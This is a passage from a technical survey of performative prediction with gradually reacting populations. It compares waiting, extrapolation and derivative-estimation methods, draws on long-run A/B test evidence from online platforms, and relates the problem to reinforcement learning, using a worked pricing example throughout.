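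The estimated responses to price have problems too. On two of the four blocks, higher prices appeared to increase occupancy. More likely, demand was growing for other reasons and SFpark raised prices in response. Something similar may have happened on Beach Street. The price there rose by $1.25 under a rule that required occupancy above 80%, but the fitted line stays at or below 61% at those prices. No driver faced the algorithms' prices, so we can't learn from the simulation how much San Francisco would have gained from them.

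### Using the rounds spent waiting

Both of these algorithms ignore the data from every round except the last in each wait. Liu and colleagues developed a method that uses all the rounds. The learner keeps the same random direction $u$ for a whole period of $n$ rounds, but updates the model after every round:

1. Deploy the current model plus $\delta u$, and calculate the one-point gradient estimate from the new data point.
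2. After round $m$ of the period, take a step against this estimate, with the step size multiplied by $\omega^{n-m}$.
3. At the end of the period, pick a new direction and reduce both $\delta$ and the step size.

Here $\omega$ is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, chosen by the learner. (Liu and colleagues call it $\lambda$, but it is unrelated to persistence.) With $\omega=0.5$, the last round has full weight, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. The earliest rounds, which have the most biased data, hardly count. With $\omega=0$, only the last round counts, and the method reduces to ordinary waiting.

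The periods lengthen in proportion to the logarithm of $k$, the number of directions tried so far. If the persistence is 0.9 and $\omega$ is at most 0.9, the hundredth period lasts about 87 rounds. The perturbation size $\delta$ shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$, and the step size shrinks faster, as $k^{-2/3}$, to average out the extra noise from smaller perturbations.

After $T$ directions, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order $T^{-1/3}$, so halving this bound takes eight times as many directions. The bound doesn't require convexity or mixture dominance. It also doesn't require the population to follow geometric decay exactly, only to approach each long-run distribution at a geometric rate. But this guarantee is weaker than Ray and colleagues', because the gradient can be zero at points other than the optimum. In one of Liu and colleagues' test problems, it is zero at $-2$,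 0 and 4, and only 4 is optimal.

The forgetting factor affects a constant in the bound but not the exponent. A positive value improves the constant if the gradient of the long-run loss changes slowly enough. In a simulation, $\omega=0.5$ progressed faster than $\omega=0.25$ at first but fluctuated more later. In another, with five goods and a persistence of 0.9, the method earned more than two methods that didn't wait, one using loss values and the other using gradients. This is better evidence for waiting than for using the extra data.

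Up to logarithmic factors, the $T^{-1/3}$ rate is equivalent to the $\tau^{-6}$ samples that Hikima and Takeda needed for a population that reacts immediately. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that the rate is slow because the data depend on the model, not because the population reacts gradually. Judging by these upper bounds, a gradual reaction adds only a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on persistence.

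### What waiting costs

These rates are further evidence against the claim by Izzo and colleagues that derivative-free methods become "ineffective", at least if this means that the methods can't find the optimum or that they converge far more slowly. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods still work if the learner waits many rounds after each deployment. Their claim is much stronger as a practical objection. At a persistence of 0.959 per week, drivers take about 72 weeks to get 95% of the way to their long-run behaviour. Making a hundred price updates and waiting that long after each would take almost 140 years. A website whose users adapted within a day could make a hundred updates in a few months.

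Waiting also exposes people to each test model for longer. When a population reacts at once, a bad test model needs to stay in use for only one round. If applicants take a year to adapt, a bank has to make lending decisions with a model for a year to measure its long-run loss, and some applicants will rearrange their finances to suit a model that the bank then abandons. Zeroth-order methods make this worse because they choose their test directions at random, and close to the current model, about half of those directions lead to a higher long-run loss.

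Waiting can be expensive for the learner even when the new model is better. If the seller cuts the price from 8 to 5, revenue stays below the old level of 16 for four rounds, and the seller doesn't break even on the change until round ten. A seller who runs out of money or patience before then will go back to the worse price.

A company with many users can save time by testing different models on separate groups and averaging the results after a single wait. It must still wait again after the next update, and the method works only if the groups don't influence each other. This would be difficult with parking, because drivers can move from one block to the next.

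Retraining can reach a stable model without waiting, so waiting is less useful for it. Brown and colleagues analysed *delayed retraining*, in which the learner keeps each model until the population has nearly settled before retraining. To get within a distance $r$ of a stable model, their bound for delayed retraining is of order $\log^2(1/r)$ rounds, compared with $\log(1/r)$ for ordinary retraining. The square appears because the learner retrains about $\log(1/r)$ times and waits about $\log(1/r)$ rounds each time. In their loan simulation, retraining every third round always took more rounds to converge than ordinary retraining, but it needed fewer retrainings when applicants responded weakly or moderately. Delayed retraining may therefore suit a bank for which retraining is expensive.

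### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have measured how much the results of short tests differ from those of long ones. Seasons and other product changes also affect results over several months, so running a test for longer isn't enough. Hohnhold and colleagues at Google therefore compared two groups of users who saw the same version of the search ads on the same day. One group had seen this version throughout the study. The other was a fresh random sample each day from users who normally saw the old version. Since both groups saw the same version that day, any difference between them came from what they had seen before.

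Hohnhold and colleagues used this design to follow ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, in studies that typically lasted about three months. After each change, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, as expected under geometric decay, and the speed was about the same for all ten. Partly because of these results, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which they report was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have favoured showing more ads.

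The reaction can take much longer than three months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising, and kept them there for 21 months. According to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a month-long test would have suggested.

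A second Pandora experiment followed more than seven million users for 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. A single persistence can't describe both responses. A learner that stopped waiting once subscriptions had settled would underestimate the effect on listening.

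A short test can also overstate the long-run effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test of a special page that a Microsoft application showed the first time users opened it after an update, with about 300,000 users per group. Views of the regular page dropped significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third. A temporary effect isn't surprising, since the special page appeared only once, but a one-week test would have missed the recovery.

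These examples may exaggerate how often short tests lead to wrong decisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign, and that surprising reversals get too much attention in published work. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

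The workshop found that reversals are more common in content quality, aggressive monetisation of games, and some pricing tests. For example, Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and then rose above the comparison group's.

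Even when a short test gives the right sign for an effect, its estimate of the size can be badly wrong. Participants reported that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half of its long-run size. If such an effect builds up geometrically from zero, a one-week test would show only about 15% of the long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues say that most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

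The seller's problem can arise even when reversals are rare. At a persistence of 0.9, the long-run loss has a slope of $2\theta-10$, while the zeroth-order method without waiting estimates a slope of $1.1\theta-10$. The two slopes have opposite signs only at prices between 5 and 9.09. A seller who starts at 2 therefore gets the right direction from every early test and the wrong one only after passing the optimum at 5. Similarly, a company could run a long series of short tests, most of which point the right way, and still end up with too many ads.

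The evidence that reversals are rare is also limited. Two months may be too short to count as the long run, since Sigerson and colleagues note that some effects in the first Pandora experiment more than doubled between two months and a year. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the first results are very good or very bad, so the tests that continue are not a random sample.

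## Can the long-run effect be calculated without waiting?

When the seller raises the price from 4 to 7, average demand falls from 6 to 5.7 in the first round and to 5.43 in the second. The fall of 0.27 is 0.9 times the fall of 0.3 before it. If every later fall is also 0.9 times the previous one, they add up to $0.3/(1-0.9)=3$, so demand will settle at 3. As a formula,

$$\mu^*=\mu_0-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_2-2\mu_1+\mu_0}=6-\frac{0.3^2}{0.03}=3.$$

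Numerical analysts call this Aitken's delta-squared method. It gives the exact long-run demand after two rounds, while waiting takes 29 rounds to bring the error in revenue below 1. In world B of the two-worlds proof, where second-round demand is 5.55, the formula also gives the correct long-run demand, 5.4. The result is exact whenever demand at a fixed price is a linear function of the previous round's demand.

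The formula is very sensitive to noise. If the true last average is 5.43 but the seller measures 5.44, the formula gives 3.75. If the seller measures 5.42, it gives 1.5. The price of 7 then appears to earn either 26.25 or 10.5 in the long run, compared with 24 at the old price, so an error of 0.01 can reverse the decision. If demand in one shop has a standard deviation of 1, the seller needs 10,000 shops to reduce the standard error of an average to 0.01.

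For small errors, the formula multiplies an error in the last average by $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which is 100 at a persistence of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. If the seller waits longer and uses the averages from before the change, after five rounds and after ten, $\lambda^5$ replaces $\lambda$, and the factor at a persistence of 0.9 falls from 100 to about 6.

### From extrapolation to a gradient

Extrapolating gives the long-run demand at one price, but the seller also wants to know which way to move the price. Izzo and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, Stateful Performative Gradient Descent, which extends their earlier method for populations that react at once. It assumes that the learner knows the general form of the data distribution but not its parameter $\mu$, which for the seller is average demand. The parameter follows an unknown rule

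$$\mu_t=m(\theta_t,\mu_{t-1}).$$

The function $m$ has a derivative $\partial_1 m$ with respect to the model and a derivative $\partial_2 m$ with respect to the previous state. For the seller, these are $-0.1$ and $0.9$. With many parameters, they are matrices.

The long-run parameter is the one that the rule leaves unchanged, $\mu^*(\theta)=m(\theta,\mu^*(\theta))$. Differentiating both sides gives

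$$\frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta}=\partial_1 m+\partial_2 m\,\frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta}=(I-\partial_2 m)^{-1}\,\partial_1 m.$$

In the pricing example this is $(1-0.9)^{-1}\times(-0.1)=-1$, which is correct. The inverse equals the sum $I+\partial_2m+(\partial_2m)^2+\cdots$, so the formula adds the response in the first round, $-0.1$, to its effects in later rounds, $-0.09$, $-0.081$ and so on. Izzo and colleagues describe this as "simulating" the wait.

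Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Deploy the current model and estimate $\mu_t$ from the sample.
2. Subtract the latest round's model, previous state and new state from those of each recent round, and fit a linear relationship to the differences. Its coefficients are the estimates of $\partial_1m$ and $\partial_2m$.
3. Calculate $d\mu^*/d\theta$ from these two estimates.
4. Calculate the learning and steering terms of the long-run gradient, using the present $\mu_t$ in place of the unknown $\mu^*(\theta_t)$.
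5. Take a gradient step, and add a small random perturbation.

The seller can do this with the same three averages. A price of 4 and a previous demand of 6 led to a demand of 6; a price of 7 and a previous demand of 6 led to 5.7; and a price of 7 and a previous demand of 5.7 led to 5.43. Between the first two cases, only the price changes. It rises by 3 and the resulting demand falls by 0.3, so $\partial_1m=-0.1$. Between the last two, only the previous demand changes. It falls by 0.3 and the resulting demand falls by 0.27, so $\partial_2m=0.9$.

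With the current demand of 5.43, the estimated slope of the long-run loss at a price of 7 is $-5.43+7=1.57$. The true slope is 4, but the estimate has the right sign, so the seller lowers the price. With a step size of 0.3 and no noise, the price is 5.07 by the tenth round.

### Why the steps must be slow, and why they must be random

The estimate of 1.57 was too low because demand had not yet fallen to 3. The algorithm corrects for this only indirectly, by taking small steps that give the population time to catch up while the learner is still optimising. Izzo and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the distance between $\mu_t$ and $\mu^*(\theta_t)$ is at most proportional to the step size, apart from logarithmic factors.

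But if the steps are too small, successive rounds are nearly identical, and errors in the measured averages are larger than the differences that the algorithm needs in step 2. The steps must also vary in direction. A seller with five goods who always raises all five prices together can't tell which price reduced demand for which good. The random perturbations ensure that the models vary in every direction. Izzo and colleagues need them for the proof but say that a learner can often leave them out in practice.

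Write $\eta$ for the step size, $\sigma$ for the size of the perturbations, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest error in the estimates of $\mu$. (In earlier sections $\varepsilon$ was the strength of the population's response.) The error in the estimated derivatives of $m$ is then of order

$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta\sigma^2}.$$

The first part comes from curvature in $m$, which matters more when the steps are large, and the second from measurement errors.

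### The guarantee

After $T$ deployments, with suitable choices of $\eta$ and $\sigma$, the algorithm satisfies with high probability

$$\min_{1\le t\le T}\|\nabla L^*(\theta_t)\|^2=\tilde O\big(T^{-1/5}+\varepsilon^{1/5}\big).$$

The exponent of $\tfrac15$ comes from balancing the errors. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\varepsilon/\sigma}$ makes the two parts of the derivative error equal, at $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma^{-3/2}$. The perturbations themselves add an error of order $\sigma$ to each gradient. The derivative error and the perturbation error are equal when $\sigma=\varepsilon^{1/5}$. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/T$, the number of rounds is the limiting factor and $1/T$ replaces $\varepsilon$.

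At this rate, halving the bound takes 32 times as many deployments and an $\varepsilon$ that is 32 times smaller, which requires about 1,000 times as much data in each deployment. For a fixed sample size, the $\varepsilon^{1/5}$ term remains however many deployments there are. Liu and colleagues' zeroth-order method, which waits for the long-run effect, needs eight times as many test directions to halve its bound, with only one data point per round. The theorem therefore doesn't show that calculating the long-run effect is faster than waiting for it. It also applies only to the best model that the learner deployed, and doesn't identify which one that was.

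The proof makes the following assumptions:

- The data have a normal distribution with a fixed covariance and an unknown mean. Other known families with light tails would also work.
- The size of $\partial_2m$ is at most some $\lambda<1$ for every model and every state.
- Every change in the model moves the population in the next round by at least a certain amount per unit of change, and at most by another. (The paper states the lower limit for $\partial_2m$, but the proof needs it for $\partial_1m$.)
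- The loss, its gradient and the range of $\mu$ are bounded, and so are the second derivatives of $m$ and $L^*$.
- Every estimate of $\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

A bank would probably find the assumption about the distribution hardest to satisfy, since real applicants' data don't come from a known family of distributions with a few unknown parameters. The lower limit on the response is also doubtful, because people are unlikely to react to every parameter of a complicated model. Even a seller's loss $-\theta z$ is unbounded if demand is normally distributed.

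The proof also requires the algorithm to look back over a number of rounds that grows as $d^4/(1-\lambda)^8$, ignoring logarithmic and other factors. At a persistence of 0.9, the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^8$ alone is 100 million. Izzo and colleagues say they did not try to make the constants small. In their experiments, the algorithm looked back over only $2d$ to $3d$ rounds, or over the whole history, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

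### Experiments with a simulated population

The linear test is the one with 50 deployments in which the zeroth-order method fell further short as persistence rose. The learner sets five numbers between $-5$ and $5$. Izzo and colleagues varied $k$, the number of rounds the population needs to close 99% of the gap to its long-run mean. The persistence, which is the share of the gap that remains after each round, is $\lambda=0.01^{1/k}$. (They print $\delta=0.01^{1/k}$ for the share that closes in each round, which should be $1-0.01^{1/k}$.) In the slowest case, $k$ was 64 and the persistence was 0.93.

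Stateful Performative Gradient Descent got close to the optimum at every speed. Performative gradient descent, the earlier method for immediate reactions, declined like the zeroth-order method, even though both could wait up to 20 rounds between updates.

These results depend on very accurate measurements. The error in the mean had a standard deviation of 0.001, which requires a million data points in every round if individual points have a standard deviation of 1. At this noise level, the method still did better than the others at $k=128$, but no better at $k=512$ and above. Without noise, it remained nearly optimal even at $k=2048$.

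Izzo and colleagues attribute the decline to measurement errors larger than $\partial_2m$, but in these cases $\partial_2m$ is close to 1. Instead, the one-round response $\partial_1m$ and the difference $1-\lambda$ become tiny. Extrapolation fails for the same reason, because the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ is about 12,000 at $k=512$.

The method also had an advantage in tuning that a real learner wouldn't have. With five parameters, Izzo and colleagues tuned it on a grid of 210 combinations of step size, perturbation size and look-back period. A bank has only one population of applicants, and it can't reset that population to test each combination.

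In a nonlinear test, the speed of the reaction depended on the current mean. Each coordinate of the mean moved a share $0.684^{\mu^2}$ of the way to its long-run value in each round, so the reaction was immediate at a mean of 0 but slow at a mean of 3. The new method converged to the optimum and the others did not. Its gradient estimate exploded in a small fraction of runs, so Izzo and colleagues limited the length of the gradient.

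The explosions may have come from the response map, which is not a contraction. Suppose the long-run mean is 0. In one round, a population with a mean of 2 moves to 1.56, while one with a mean of 3 moves only to 2.90, so the two get further apart. At a mean of 2, $\partial_2m$ is 1.45, which gives the factor $1/(1-\partial_2m)$ the wrong sign. Between means of 2 and 0, $\partial_2m$ passes through 1, where this factor is infinite.

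The method also worked when the population overshot its long-run mean. In this test, the mean landed alternately above and below that value, with 87% of the distance remaining after each round. The same formula applies even though $\partial_2m$ is negative.

The spam-filter simulation was easier. At a persistence of 0.75, the spammers need about 16 rounds to get 99% of the way to their long-run behaviour, but the new method found the optimum in six deployments. The zeroth-order method and performative gradient descent also found it, though more slowly. Repeated gradient descent ended at the stable model, whose loss was roughly 10% higher.

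### When people react only to a score

Estimating the derivatives takes at least $2d$ differences between rounds, which would be hopeless for a neural network with millions of parameters. However, Izzo and colleagues point out that people rarely react to a model's individual parameters. Loan applicants react to their credit scores, for instance. If the response depends on the model only through a few numbers $s(\theta,\mu)$, and the learner knows the function $s$, then the learner needs to estimate only how the population reacts to those numbers. The chain rule gives the rest:

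$$\partial_1m=\frac{\partial \bar m}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\bar m$ is the rule for the next state in terms of the score and the previous state.

They tested this with the single score $s=\theta^\top\mu$ and the response $\mu_t=(1-s)\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is a fixed vector. Both the ordinary method and the version that used the score reached the optimum, but the version that used the score converged faster. In this test, many changes to the model leave the score unchanged and so have no effect on the population. This violates one of the theorem's assumptions, but the ordinary method still succeeded.

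The shortcut reduces the number of responses to the model that the learner must estimate, but not the number of parameters that describe the population. If the data distribution were very complicated, a learner with a one-number score would still have many parameters to estimate.

### If the learner already knows the sensitivity

He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, avoid the assumption about the form of the distribution by describing how each individual changes. In the notation used here, a person's data follow

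$$z_t=f(z_{t-1},\theta_t,w),$$

where $w$ is a trait that stays fixed, such as the person's original opinion. Under a fixed model, the person's data settle at a long-run value. Its derivative with respect to the model, the *sensitivity* $S$, has the same form as before:

$$S=(I-\partial_zf)^{-1}\,\partial_\theta f.$$

In each round the learner samples some people and takes a step against the average of

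$$g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)+S^\top\nabla_z\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

For the seller, $S=-1$ and $g=-z+\theta$. This method is like the gradient algorithm of Ray and colleagues, except that the learner updates the model in every round and uses the full long-run response, without scaling it down to the share that has occurred so far.

If $f$ is a contraction and the loss is smooth enough, the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$. This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems when the model doesn't affect the data. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, compared with 32 times for Stateful Performative Gradient Descent. One reason is that this learner starts with the sensitivity, so it doesn't have to estimate it from noisy differences.

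The proof tracks the Wasserstein distance between the current population and its long-run distribution. In each round, this distance shrinks by a constant factor, then grows in proportion to the change in the model. With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the accumulated bias from data that has not yet settled is too small to worsen the convergence rate.

A slow population still limits the learner's step size, and the permitted size shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-\lambda$ when persistence is high. For the same long-run response, raising persistence from 0.9 to 0.99 then increases the number of rounds in the guarantee about a hundredfold. The guarantee gives only an upper bound, and the learner may need far fewer rounds in practice.

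He and colleagues also consider a learner who can follow only a fixed group of $N$ people. This adds an error of order $N^{-2/r}$ to the bound, where $r\ge3$ is the number of dimensions of the fixed trait. With 20 dimensions, halving this error takes 1,024 times as many people.

In one simulation by He and colleagues, a political party adjusts its position to appeal to 1,000 voters with opinions on 20 issues. Voters who agree with the party move towards it, those who disagree move away, and everyone keeps some attachment to their original opinions. The researchers compared their method with two others that had no steering term, one updating the party's position every round and the other every five rounds.

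Their method came closer to the best position that an optimiser with full information found, and the voters' final opinions were almost the same as under that position. When voters had little attachment to their original opinions, the advantage was smaller and the method with updates every five rounds split them into two camps. These dynamics are not a contraction, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

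In another simulation, a recommender system set prices for 100 items. The new method came much closer to the optimum than the same two alternatives and a zeroth-order method, which converged slowly. But the persistence was only 0.2, so 80% of any response happened in the first round. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using a steering term than for calculating a slow response in advance.

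In both simulations, He and colleagues calculated the sensitivities from the population's true equations. They suggest that a learner could estimate the sensitivities from past decisions and samples, as engineers do for physical systems, but they leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

### When the model of the dynamics is wrong

All of these methods replace the missing unbiased oracle with a model of the dynamics. The learner observes short-run responses and uses the model to estimate the long-run response from them. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

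Suppose the seller correctly measures a one-round response of $-0.1$ but uses a wrong estimate, $\hat\lambda$, of the persistence, whose true value is 0.9. The seller then calculates a long-run response of $-0.1/(1-\hat\lambda)$ and, with small steps, settles at a price of $10/\big(1+0.1/(1-\hat\lambda)\big)$.

| Assumed persistence $\hat\lambda$ | Calculated long-run response | Final price | Long-run revenue |
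|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 9.09 | 8.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 8.33 | 13.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.95 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.99 | −10 | 0.91 | 8.26 |

A moderate error in the estimated persistence reduces revenue only a little. A seller who assumes a persistence of 0.8 gets 89% of the possible revenue, while a seller who ignores the gradual reaction gets 33%. But overestimating the persistence can reduce revenue as much as ignoring the reaction altogether. If the estimate is slightly above 1, the calculated response changes sign, so the seller believes that higher prices attract customers and raises the price to 10.

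The form of the model can also be wrong. Suppose half the customers have a persistence of 0.5 and the other half have a persistence of 0.99. After the price rises from 4 to 7, total demand falls from 6 to 5.235 and then to 4.845. Extrapolating from these figures as if all customers had the same persistence gives a long-run demand of 4.44, but the true value is still 3. The seller therefore expects to earn 31.1 per round in the long run and keeps the new price, which will eventually earn 21 per round, less than the 24 earned at the old price.

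A seller would not notice the mistake in the next round, when the extrapolation predicts a demand of 4.646 and the true average is 4.643. By round ten the prediction is 4.44 and the true average is 4.36, a gap that a seller with noisy data could still miss. Such mixtures of speeds occur in practice. At Pandora, paid subscriptions settled much sooner than listening did.

Using a wrong model of the response can still be better than using no model. For populations that react at once, *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) bounds the extra loss from using an estimated response model by the sum of the model's misspecification error and its statistical error. The statistical error shrinks quickly because the model has few parameters, so a roughly correct model may beat a zeroth-order method for any realistic amount of data. In the pricing example with two groups of customers, a seller who relied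 on the extrapolated response of $-0.52$ would settle at a price of 6.58 and earn 22.5, while one who used the zeroth-order method without waiting would settle at 7.97 and earn 16.2.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the model that looks optimal and the one that is optimal. One of its examples fits a straight line to a quadratic response, with models spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. However strong the squared term is, it doesn't affect the slope of the best-fitting line here, because its contributions on the two sides of zero cancel. The learner would get the slope at zero right but miss the curvature.

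A learner who suspects the model is wrong can deploy the supposed optimum and measure its loss in one round if people react at once. If they react gradually, this check requires the wait the model was supposed to avoid. In the example with two groups, the gap between predicted and actual demand takes about 19 rounds to reach 0.2. Extrapolating again from three successive rounds at that point would give almost exactly 3, but would multiply an error in the last average by about 10,000.

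## Is the step from bandits to Markov decision processes the right comparison?

Izzo and colleagues compared the added difficulty of a gradual reaction to the gap between bandit problems and reinforcement learning, but they didn't say which kind of reinforcement learning they meant. The comparison is accurate only for problems that run forever without restarting. Even in those problems, a learner who wants one good model has an easier task than a general reinforcement learner.

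An MDP consists of a state, an action, a transition and a reward. In stateful performative prediction, these are:

- **State:** the current data distribution $d_{t-1}$. For the seller, this is average demand $\mu_{t-1}$.
- **Action:** the deployed model $\theta_t$.
- **Transition:** $d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$. This is deterministic, although MDPs in general allow random transitions.
- **Reward:** minus the one-round loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_t}[\ell(z;\theta_t)]$.

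Kehrenberg and colleagues give the same mapping, except that they name the performative risk as the reward. Taken literally, that would make the reward depend only on the deployed model. The population's memory would then not affect the rewards, and the problem would be a bandit again. The reward has to be the loss the learner actually suffers in each round.

The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, and the overall data distribution isn't always enough. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the population is divided into equal groups that respond to successively older models. If the learner deploys the same three models in a different order, the overall mixture can be the same, but the next round will be different. The state must then include each group's distribution separately.

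When $\lambda=0$, the old distribution does not affect the new one, so each reward depends only on the model deployed in that round. This is a bandit problem with one arm for every possible model. The seller has an arm for every price between 0 and 10.

### How far ahead the seller looks

Suppose a planner knows all the rules of the pricing example and only has to choose the prices. The planner weights revenue $k$ rounds from now by $g^k$, where $g$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $g=0$ only the current round matters, and as $g$ approaches 1 later rounds matter almost as much as the current one.

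To find the price at which the planner settles, suppose the price has been $\theta$ for a long time, so that demand is $10-\theta$. The planner considers raising the price by a small amount $h$ for a single round:

1. The higher price brings in an extra $(10-\theta)h$ in that round.
2. Demand falls by $(1-\lambda)h$ in the same round, by $(1-\lambda)\lambda h$ in the next, by $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2h$ in the one after, and so on.
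3. Each lost unit of demand costs $\theta$. With discounting, the total cost is $\theta h(1-\lambda)\big(1+g\lambda+(g\lambda)^2+\cdots\big)=\theta h\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1-g\lambda}$.

The planner leaves the price alone only if the gain equals the cost, which gives

$$\theta=\frac{10}{1+\dfrac{1-\lambda}{1-g\lambda}}.$$

(Checking single-round changes is enough because the discounted total is a concave function of the whole sequence of prices.) At a persistence of 0.9, the results are:

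| Discount factor $g$ | Final price | Long-run revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.09 | 8.26 |
| 0.5 | 8.46 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.55 | 22.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.22 | 24.95 |
| approaching 1 | 5 | 25 |

The zeroth-order method ended up at the price of 9.09 when it treated each round's loss as the long-run loss. A learner who applies a bandit method to this problem therefore behaves like a planner who ignores the future. If customers react at once, the formula gives a price of 5 for every $g$, so ignoring the future does not increase the loss in a bandit problem.

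The planner has to look further ahead when people react more slowly. At a persistence of 0.99, a discount factor of 0.9 leads to a price of 9.16, and even a discount factor of 0.99 leads to 6.66. The long-run loss is the limit as the discount factor $g$ approaches 1.

### Delayed credit

A price increase is hard for the seller to judge because it raises revenue immediately, while most of the lost sales come later. Suppose the price has settled at 5 and the seller charges 6 for one round. Demand drops from 5 to 4.9 and revenue rises from 25 to 29.4, a gain of 4.4. The seller then returns to 5, but demand recovers slowly, so revenue is 0.45 below normal in the next round, 0.405 below in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to 4.5, so the increase was a mistake, but the running total stays positive until the 37th round after the return to 5.

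Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. If the seller changed the price several more times during those 37 rounds, the effects of all the changes would overlap, and the seller would have to work out which change caused which loss.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms handle this by estimating a *value function*, which gives the future reward expected from each state. For a seller who charges 5 and doesn't discount, an extra unit of demand at the end of a round leads to 0.9 extra sales in the next round, 0.81 in the one after, and 9 in total, which are worth 45. Knowing this figure, the seller could judge the price of 6 after one round. That price earned 4.4 more in the round but left demand 0.1 lower, which costs 4.5 in later rounds. Stateful Performative Gradient Descent uses the same geometric sum to calculate the long-run response from the one-round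 response.

So far the comparison holds up well. A learner can ignore the future in a bandit problem but not in an MDP, just as it can when a population reacts immediately but not when the population reacts gradually. However, Izzo and colleagues made the comparison right after pointing out that the learner has no unbiased estimate of the long-run loss, and not every MDP has this problem.

### Episodes and resets

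In much of reinforcement learning, experience comes in *episodes*, such as games of chess that each start from the same position. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) considers a learner who picks a policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. The first state of each episode always comes from the same distribution.

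In such a problem, the total reward from one full episode under a policy is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, which is the average total reward per episode. Early actions affect later states, but this causes no bias because the value includes those effects.

This also works for discounted rewards, even if an episode could last forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the learner stops after each round with a 5% chance and adds up the undiscounted rewards. A reward $k$ rounds after the first enters the sum with probability $0.95^k$, which equals its discounted weight. The variance is finite if the rewards are bounded, whereas the random-stopping estimate of long-run revenue has infinite variance when each round has a fresh sample of customers.

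An episodic MDP is therefore like a bandit problem in which every policy is an arm. It is harder than an ordinary bandit problem mainly because there are so many policies. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million ways to assign an action to each state. When a population starts to react gradually, the problem gets harder for a different reason. The bank still has the same candidate models, but it no longer has an unbiased estimate of how good each one is.

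Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt suggested in 2020 that reinforcement learning can count as a case of performative prediction. One way to see this is to treat the policy as the model, a whole episode as one data point, and minus the total reward as the loss. If every episode starts afresh, the distribution of episodes depends only on the current policy, so the problem is *stateless*. On this view, episodic reinforcement learning belongs with bandits rather than with populations that react gradually.

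A seller usually can't start afresh, because customers remember the old price. A chain could come close by testing a price of 7 in new towns where demand starts at 6. If each test lasts 20 rounds, average revenue per round is 29.3, and the tests estimate this without bias, but long-run revenue is 21. Resets allow a fair comparison between prices over 20 rounds, but they don't measure the long-run loss.

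The right counterpart is therefore the *continuing, average-reward* problem, in which a single run never restarts and the objective is the average reward over an ever longer time. The long-run loss of a model $\theta$ is minus the average reward of the policy that deploys $\theta$ in every state. The rewards in any finite stretch depend on its starting state, so their average is generally a biased estimate of the long-run average. For the same reason, a seller's estimate of the long-run loss is generally biased just after a price rise.

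Stateful performative prediction is still easier than continuing problems in general, because the transition map is a contraction. In a general MDP, one bad action can do permanent damage, as when a robot falls down a flight of stairs. Under a contraction, the effects of every past deployment fade. If a price of 7 has reduced demand to 3, the seller can effectively reset demand by going back to a price of 4. The reset is slow and expensive, and it takes 33 rounds to bring demand within 0.1 of its old level of 6.

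### What the learner already knows

A general reinforcement learner doesn't know the reward function and sees only the reward for the action it took. A bank, by contrast, can calculate any model's loss on the current population, whether people react immediately or over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that algorithms designed for performative prediction can therefore be more efficient than general reinforcement learning, even in the stateful case.

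This advantage doesn't provide the missing estimate. The worlds in the two-worlds proof have the same loss function and differ only in their transition maps. A seller who knows the loss can calculate that a price of 10 would earn 57 from a demand of 5.7, but not what demand will be in the next round or in a year.

The learner also does not always see the whole state, which makes the problem *partially observable* in the language of reinforcement learning. A sample only approximates the current distribution, and the data may leave out part of the state entirely. When half the customers react quickly and half slowly, the state consists of two averages, but the seller observes only total demand. Extrapolation failed in that example because different combinations of the two averages can produce the same total now but different demand in later rounds.

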